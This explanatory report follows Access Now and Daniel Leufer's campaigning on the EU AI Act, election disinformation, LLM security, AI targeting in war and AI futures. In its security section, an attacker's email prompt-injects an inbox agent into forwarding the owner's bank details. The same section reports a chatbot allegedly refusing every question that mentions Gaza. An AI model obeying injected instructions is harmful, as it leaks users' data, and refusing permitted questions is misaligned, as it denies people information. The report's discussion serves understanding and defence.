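On 30 November 2021, 115 organisations responded to the Commission's proposal with joint demands. They asked lawmakers to delete the exceptions to the proposed ban on biometric identification, and to ban emotion recognition and the sorting of people by protected characteristics. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, Access Now drafted the demands with EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Panoptykon Foundation, epicenter.works, the European Disability Forum, Bits of Freedom, Fair Trials, the migrants' rights network PICUM and the consumer group ANEC. Sarah Chander, who had reviewed drafts for AI Myths, led the coalition's core group.

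The campaigners then concentrated on the European Parliament. In spring 2023 their demands to its members included a full ban on remote biometric identification. According to Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* (2023), committees voted for several bans in May and the whole Parliament adopted them in June. The campaign may have helped, but the EU's data protection authorities had called for the same prohibitions, and their opinion probably influenced Parliament too.

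Parliament's text was only a negotiating position, so the coalition spent the second half of 2023 defending it during the trilogues. Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023) contains the demands that 150 organisations issued on 12 July. A joint statement in September addressed the definition of high-risk systems. On 23 October, Access Now and eleven other groups wrote to Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who led Parliament's negotiating team. In Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), the twelve groups warned that a deal that sacrificed the bans and other protections would make two and a half years of work worthless.

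### Biometric mass surveillance

Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Police can do it live, as people pass a camera, or later from recordings. The coalition wanted a ban on both in publicly accessible places, for all users and without exceptions.

The case for a total ban depends on what happens to people the police are not looking for. To find one suspect in a railway station, the software has to measure every face that passes the camera, so limiting the purpose of a search does not limit who is scanned. Governments answered that police needed the technology to fight serious crimes. Their examples, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, were child sexual exploitation and terrorist attacks. This is a strong argument, because an abducted child has rights too, and a total ban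 would apply even when the police had a photograph and only a few hours to act.

The governments largely won. The Act bans live identification by police with three exceptions, which the Italian digital rights group Hermes Center summarized as searching for certain victims, searching for certain suspects, and preventing terrorist attacks. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. Thierry Breton, the responsible European commissioner, called this "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Access Now replied in *Human rights protections…with exceptions* (2023) that a ban with three exceptions is a guidebook for using the technology.

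Access Now is right that the ban is only partial, but prior approval is a real limit on the police, and the Act has larger gaps elsewhere. It does not ban identification from recordings at all. The rationale that delay reduces the harm is weak, because a protester is hardly better off if police identify them a week after a march rather than on the day. The Act also exempts systems used solely for national security, even if a private company runs them. The campaigners' final assessment, Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), warns that a government could use this exemption to introduce mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards.

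The coalition also wanted a complete ban on emotion recognition. Parliament voted to forbid it in workplaces, education, policing and migration control, but under pressure from national governments the negotiators removed policing and migration control from the ban. They also allowed medical and safety uses everywhere. Access Now objected that companies already sell "aggression detection" systems that rate images of Black men as more aggressive than those of white men, and that a school could install one in the name of safety. The evidence Leufer had used in São Paulo also counts against the compromise, because if a scowl is poor proof of anger in an office, it is also poor proof in an asylum interview.

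The negotiators did ban the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet and security cameras to build facial recognition databases. Clearview AI built its database this way, and Leufer had said that the company's product should not exist.

On 16 October 2023, while the trilogues were under way, Access Now published "Bodily harms: mapping the risks of emerging biometric tech", which it lists among Leufer's publications. The paper is about biometric products that are designed around an idea of a "normal" body and marginalize everyone who doesn't fit it. A ban on identification would not stop this. For instance, software that treated an unusual way of walking as suspicious would single out some disabled people without identifying them. The coalition's July demands had included a ban on automated behaviour detection in public places, which would cover such software.

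### Who decides that a system is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as assessing job applicants or deciding who receives welfare benefits. In the Commission's draft, every system meant for a listed use had to meet the duties for high-risk systems. Access Now reports that as the list grew longer, companies and governments became worried and lobbied for a filter.

Access Now's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* describes two proposed changes to the rule for classifying AI systems as high-risk, as they stood in September 2023. The Council wanted to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted to cover only systems that posed a "significant risk". A developer who thought its system posed no such risk would notify a national authority, which would have three months to respond. More than 100 organisations,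 including the European consumer federation BEUC, asked legislators to restore the Commission's original rule. They argued that both versions would let companies decide whether the law applied to them, which would reward unscrupulous developers and overload the authorities. Parliament's legal service also criticized Parliament's version, but the leading members kept it, according to Digital Watch's *MEPs forge ahead with high-risk AI classification despite legal concerns*.

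The adopted version is Article 6(3). A system on the list escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, which the law ties to whether it materially influences decisions. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, it must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
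- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets.

Suppose a company sells a university software for handling applications. Annex III covers systems that determine admission to education, so the software is high-risk by default. If it only sorts the forms by the level of study applied for, it performs a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give almost exactly this example. The company can then declare the software exempt without anyone's permission, but it must record its reasons before the sale, enter the system in an EU register (a duty that legislators later considered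 deleting) and show its reasons to a national authority on request.

Now the company adds a feature that ranks applicants by the grades they are likely to get. It might call the ranking preparatory, because an admissions officer still makes the decision. That argument fails on the Commission's reading, because a preparatory tool may supply general information but may not evaluate the individual case. The ranking is also profiling, because it uses personal data to predict how someone will perform. The software is therefore high-risk. But the company makes this judgement itself, and if it is wrong, applicants go without the high-risk protections until an authority notices.

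The filter is narrower than the ones the coalition attacked in September 2023. The profiling rule alone keeps most tools that score people in the high-risk category. The coalition later exaggerated when it called the classification a "self-regulatory exercise", because the law sets the criteria and authorities can enforce them. But the campaigners have the stronger argument about how companies' assessments are checked. The final text dropped Parliament's proposal to give an authority three months to respond, and Lewis and colleagues were still asking in 2025 who would verify the assessments. The public also cannot read a company's explanation when its customer is a police or migration authority. The Commission defends the filter as a way to keep the duties proportionate in each case. The duties for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how many companies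 will misuse the filter.

### The deal and the vote

The negotiators reached their deal late on 8 December 2023. Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who presented it to the press, said it contained "no loopholes". Leufer told reporters that, despite any gains, "huge flaws will remain in this final text".

When Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024, Access Now headed its press release "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement". Common Dreams' *Landmark Artificial Intelligence Act in EU Slammed as Rights 'Failure'* attributes nearly the same words to Leufer himself. In Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024), he accused EU officials of setting "the lowest bar possible".

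The joint assessment that Amnesty published three weeks later, with Leufer among its eleven named contributors, is more measured. In it, the coalition takes credit for persuading lawmakers to require fundamental rights impact assessments, and to require disclosures from organisations that use high-risk systems as well as from the systems' makers. AlgorithmWatch also credits campaigners with both changes. This evidence comes from the campaigners themselves and credits a coalition, so it shows at most that Leufer shared in the achievement. The table compares the main demands of July 2023 with the law.

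| Demand | Adopted law |
|---|---|
| Ban all remote biometric identification in public places | Bans live use by police, with exceptions; allows use on recordings |
| Ban predictive policing | Bans some predictions about individuals |
| Ban emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Ban biometric sorting by sensitive traits | Partial ban |
| Ban risk profiling and predictive systems in migration control | No such ban |
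| No blanket exemption for national security | Exemption included |
| Remove the filter for high-risk systems | Filter kept, with four conditions and a profiling rule |
| Impact assessments by all users of high-risk systems, with affected people involved | Required of public bodies and some private users; no duty to involve affected people |
| Public registration of high-risk uses | Required of public authorities; police and migration entries are not public |
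| Rights to complain and to be represented | Right to complain, but no right to representation |
| Accessibility for disabled people in all AI systems | Required for high-risk systems only |
| Same rules for systems that EU companies export | Not included |
| Clear duties for makers of general-purpose AI | Included |

Parliament's negotiators defended the result. On the day of the vote, Benifei said that, thanks to Parliament, Europe would ban unacceptable AI practices and protect the rights of workers and citizens. Tudorache said that the EU had tied AI to the values its societies are based on. Lewis and colleagues give them some support, since the Act creates legal duties in many areas that companies had handled through voluntary ethics.

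Leufer's phrase "lowest bar possible" is hard to accept because the Commission's draft set a lower one, without the impact assessments or the right to complain. His criticism is fairer if the Act is compared with the text Parliament adopted in June 2023, because Parliament's negotiators gave up most of the restrictions that text would have placed on police and migration authorities.

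## Work since the AI Act was adopted (March 2024 to 2026)

In early December 2026 Access Now still listed Leufer as Senior Policy Analyst and Emerging Technologies Policy Lead. After the AI Act passed, his work expanded beyond that law to elections, chatbot security and the use of AI in war. His profile also lists an open letter on online age verification and a publication on six years of the GDPR. The newest item is dated 15 June 2026. Access Now published more material on AI in July and October, but none of it appears under his name.

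Leufer did most of this work on behalf of Access Now or a coalition, so it is good evidence of the positions he advocates professionally but weaker evidence of what he would say on his own.

### Generative AI and elections

In 2024, when about half the world's population had the chance to vote, Access Now was sceptical of warnings that generative AI would fill the campaigns with convincing lies. Politicians, journalists and campaigners had raised this concern about the technology, which produces text, images, audio and video on request. On 4 July, Access Now published *Generative AI and election disinformation*, a post listed on Leufer's profile, which calls the focus on AI "somewhat of a red herring".

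Access Now accepted that generative AI makes false content cheaper and faster to produce, and that the text can be persuasive. But a fake video does little damage until people see it, and Access Now knew of no solid evidence that cheaper fakes had increased demand for them. Fakes spread through advertising targeted using personal data and through recommendation systems tuned to hold people's attention, both of which work just as well for lies written by people.

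Access Now expected more from enforcing the EU's ban on advertising based on profiling than from labels on AI content or detection tools. Labels may lead readers to assume that everything without a label is true, and detection tools raise false alarms, particularly in languages other than English. The EU's ban is narrower than the post suggests, since it covers only profiling that uses sensitive data, such as political opinions, and the profiling of children.

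In the post, Access Now answered "maybe" to the question of whether generative AI was making disinformation worse. Deepfakes had circulated widely during India's election without appearing to change many minds, but the American election was still four months away.

Later evidence supports the sceptics. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay reviewed the 2023 and 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects did not happen. Older influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more. The Munich Security Conference still advises vigilance because the tools are becoming more persuasive and AI content more common.

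Access Now was therefore right about 2024, but its argument about distribution does not cover chatbots, which can reach voters without a recommendation system. It did worry about chatbots giving wrong polling dates or misdescribing candidates, and noted that Google had stopped Gemini from answering election questions, but it treated this as a problem of errors. A company or government could also deliberately slant a popular chatbot to influence people through their conversations with it, and rules on advertising would not stop that.

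### Artificial Insecurity

Leufer returned to chatbots in February 2026 with *Artificial Insecurity*, a series of three posts on large language models (LLMs), the systems that chatbots run on. A bibliographic record appears to credit the second post jointly to Vlad and Leufer. The series uses the three standard aims of information security: confidentiality (only authorised people can see data), integrity (data are complete, trustworthy and not altered without permission) and availability (a system works when people need it).

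The first post, on confidentiality, describes a database that the Chinese company DeepSeek had left open on the internet. Wiz Research, a security team, found it in January 2025. It contained users' chat histories and secret keys. Access Now saw this as typical of an industry that neglects basic precautions.

AI agents create a harder problem. If someone asks an agent to sort an inbox, it may follow instructions in an attacker's email to forward the owner's bank details. Such an agent has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and the ability to send information out. End-to-end encryption, which Access Now has long defended, gives little protection here because the agent reads messages on the owner's device after they are decrypted.

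The main example for integrity is a study of two months of American court cases, which found more than 22 in which a filing cited court decisions that did not exist. Access Now calls such errors "failed approximations" rather than the usual "hallucinations", because a model produces true and false answers in the same way, by predicting a likely response. Treating these errors as integrity problems stretches the concept, which in older software mostly concerned tampering. Access Now also goes too far when it says that we should be surprised when LLMs do *not* make mistakes, since current models often write working software and correct proofs.

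One of its remedies is to show users a model's chain of reasoning so they can find where an answer went wrong. This would only partly help, because the written reasoning can omit what actually led to the answer.

The availability post describes a professor in Germany who used ChatGPT as an assistant and a place to store files. He changed a data consent setting and permanently lost two years of work. Access Now wants developers to build in hard limits that stop agents from making irreversible changes to files, and to prefer systems that pause and ask a person when the stakes are high.

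In the same post, Access Now counts refusals as failures of availability. Google's chatbot Bard, for example, allegedly refused to answer any question that mentioned Gaza. Access Now accepts that refusing requests about self-harm or crime may be justified, but objects that outsiders can't see or dispute the rules.

### The register of exempted systems

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the package was intended to solve problems in applying the Act and to reduce the regulatory burden. One amendment would have deleted Article 49(2).

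That article is a check on the Article 6(3) filter, which the coalition had failed to remove in 2023. A company that judges its own system exempt from the high-risk rules must enter it in a public EU database. If a company declares that its university admissions software only sorts forms, a student union can find the entry and question it. Without the database, an authority could still ask the company for its reasons, but it would first have to learn that the system existed.

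On 10 February 2026, 60 organisations and individuals, with Access Now first on the list, asked legislators to keep the article. Their letter, epicenter.works' *A call to EU legislators*, warns that authorities would not notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. It adds that careful companies would lose business to competitors that exempted themselves, and that people harmed by a system could not challenge exemptions they did not know about. The signatories' best evidence was the Commission's own estimate that registration takes at most two and a half hours and costs a company €100.

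The Commission based its case on total savings, which, according to PPC Land, it estimated at between €297.2 million and €433.2 million for its wider set of simplification measures. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the aim as helping European businesses innovate and spend less on administration, and reports that most stakeholders welcomed the broader digital package. Small duties do add up, and it is a little odd to make a company register a program because it is harmless, but this supports shortening the registration form more than abolishing it.

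Legislators mostly agreed. Their deal of 7 May 2026 kept the duty to register, but according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, companies will have to supply less information. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert), and the amendments took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The letter may have helped. The Council and the responsible parliamentary committees settled their positions in March, a few weeks after it was sent, but the timing alone doesn't show what persuaded them.

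The rest of the package was worse for the campaigners. Legislators postponed the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. EDRi wanted Parliament to reject the whole deal, arguing that reopening a law before it fully applies encourages companies to lobby for more concessions.

The deal also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In its July 2024 post on elections, Access Now had named these among the real harms that people neglected while worrying about disinformation. EDRi acknowledged that the harms were severe but objected to adding new bans to a package that the Commission had presented as technical simplification.

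### AI in war

The AI Act does not cover military systems, so Leufer and his colleagues have appealed to international law instead. On 9 May 2024 Access Now published *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence*, about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. It focuses on three targeting systems. The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, Lavender proposes people, and Where is Daddy? tracks suspected militants so that the army can strike them at home.

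Much of the evidence comes from an investigation by +972 Magazine, which interviewed Israeli soldiers. They reported that Lavender was wrong about a person's link to Hamas in about 10 percent of cases. Its training data included civilian employees of the Hamas government, so it could flag people whose habits merely resembled a militant's. Before a bombing, soldiers only had to check that the target was male, which took about 20 seconds.

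Access Now compares Lavender with predictive policing, and its argument resembles the one Leufer made on AI Myths about predicting social outcomes. Access Now says that nobody has a reliable list of Hamas members to test the system against, and that more data would not solve this problem. It adds that using even an accurate system would be wrong, because it would reduce people to data points and use those to determine whether they may be killed. It therefore wants a ban on such systems and on the surveillance databases that supply their data.

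In a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Israel also rejects the charge of genocide. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding supports Access Now's position on the quality of the data, but it does not establish how carefully officers checked the results.

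The title "Artificial Genocidal Intelligence" fits badly with Leufer's earlier work, because it credits software with what people do, which the first essay on AI Myths warns against. The text is more careful than the title. It describes soldiers under pressure to produce more targets, and accuses the army of hiding its decisions behind "a veneer of algorithmic objectivity".

Two years later Access Now and Amnesty International extended the argument to other armies and the companies that supply them. In their *Joint statement on AI in warfare* of 15 June 2026, they demanded a halt to AI in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. More than 200 organisations and individuals supported the statement at first. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* mentions an update on 23 June, after which the list of supporters had 137 organisations and 165 individuals,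 including dozens who work at Google.

The immediate cause was the war on Iran. Israel and the United States reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets there in the first 48 hours, and the signatories cite an NBC investigation that found that Anthropic's model Claude and the Maven Smart System were in use. They argue that soldiers working at that speed cannot properly distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether the expected civilian deaths are proportionate. They reject the usual safeguard, a "human in the loop" who approves each strike, because a person who has seconds to accept or refuse a recommendation will mostly accept it. They call on states to stop using AI for targeting and to disclose how they use it now. They also want companies to stop selling it for that purpose, and to withhold language models from other military decisions until there is real accountability.

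Leufer contributed a quotation to the press release *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*. He said that companies cannot claim to benefit all of humanity while "raking in the profits from lucrative military contracts", and he asked for an end to "hollow ethical posturing". Here he applied his earlier criticism of ethics guidelines to arms sales.

Amnesty had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about their human rights policies, and only OpenAI had replied by the time the statement came out. Anthropic was already in a standoff with the US government over military use of its models, as JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) notes. The signatories quote Anthropic's view that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That objection is much narrower than the signatories' own, since it leaves room for AI that helps people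 choose targets.

The demand for a complete halt is hard to defend, because it would also stop an army from using AI to notice that a building on its target list had become a school. The signatories reply that AI has so far made war more destructive, but a government that accepts heavy civilian losses could cause them without AI. The signatories' case is strongest where AI lets an army approve strikes faster than anyone can check them.

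### Advanced AI and the OECD group

Leufer is a member of the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures, which discusses questions he has mostly avoided in public. According to the OECD, the group studies the medium- and long-term benefits and risks of AI, including the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence and the risk that people will be unable to control superhuman systems. Its co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for work on keeping AI under human control, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. They deliberately recruited people who disagree with one another.

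The group usually meets online for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) places it under the Chatham House Rule, which lets members repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The group's discussions informed the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), which lists ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. One of the policy priorities is to draw "red lines" for AI. Leufer has wanted red lines since 2019, but so have many others, and nothing public connects him with that recommendation.

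No detailed statement under Leufer's own name since 2023 has come to light on existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, or on the AI safety movement that tries to prevent it. The nearest evidence is in two Access Now texts listed on his profile. The 2024 publication on Gaza opens with the complaint that "doomsday scenarios" dominate public debate while armies already use much cruder systems to kill people. The last part of *Artificial Insecurity* recommends treating LLMs as a "normal technology, rather than a step toward superintelligence". The wording recalls "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose categories of AI tasks Leufer had used on AI Myths.

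The position has shifted since his 2020 essay on superintelligence. That essay rested on the limits of the technology, whereas the 2026 post accepts that the best models have "truly remarkable capabilities" and criticizes the companies' profit motives and the "quasi-religious" way people talk about their products. The newer position is easier to defend, but the two descriptions in the post's advice can both be true, because a product can be ordinary office software for most users and still help its makers build a more capable successor.

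In the post, Access Now also criticizes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers or users intend. It observes that much of the work on when a chatbot should refuse a request is done under this name, without the human rights specialists who have spent years on similar problems in content moderation. This is a fair criticism of the work on refusals. It applies less to the question that worries many safety researchers, whether a capable system might pursue aims that nobody gave it, because content moderation offers little experience of that. For agents, Access Now and many people in AI safety recommend some of the same measures, such as building hard brakes and making systems stop and ask a human.
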